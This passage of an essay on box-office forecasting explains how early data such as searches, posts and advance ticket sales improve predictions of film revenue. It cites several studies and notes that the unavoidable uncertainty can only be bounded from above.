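A forecaster can reply that the uncertainty shrinks as people start to make up their minds. Nobody could have predicted which songs would become popular in one of the eight worlds, but someone who saw the counts after the first few hundred visitors could have made a much better guess. Searches, posts and advance ticket sales give a similar early count for films. In the Korean study, adding competition and word of mouth to the number of seats cut the regression's average error over the whole run from 55% to 37%, using only information available before the film opened.

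This reply is strongest for the opening weekend of a wide release, because many of the people who will go have already decided to see the film. It is weaker for the rest of the run, which depends on what the first audiences say about the film. Even with opening-weekend data, Simonoff and Sparrow's model of total gross was typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

Late data also help least with films that start small. Few people search for or post about a film that opens on 100 screens, so pre-release data would have given little warning of the success of *My Big Fat Greek Wedding*. Forecasts for wide releases can also be wrong. *A Minecraft Movie* took about twice what the press had forecast, although forecasters had audience surveys and trailer views.

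None of this information exists yet when a studio is choosing a script. Eliashberg and colleagues' forecasts from script and budget were typically off by a factor of about 2.5. Some of that error comes from things that aren't yet determined, such as how good the finished film will be and how its first viewers will react.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the error is unavoidable, because a film can't be released again under the same conditions. A fair test on new films can only set an upper limit. If a model misses by a factor of 1.5 at a given stage, the unavoidable uncertainty is no larger than that, and a later model with better data may show that it is smaller.
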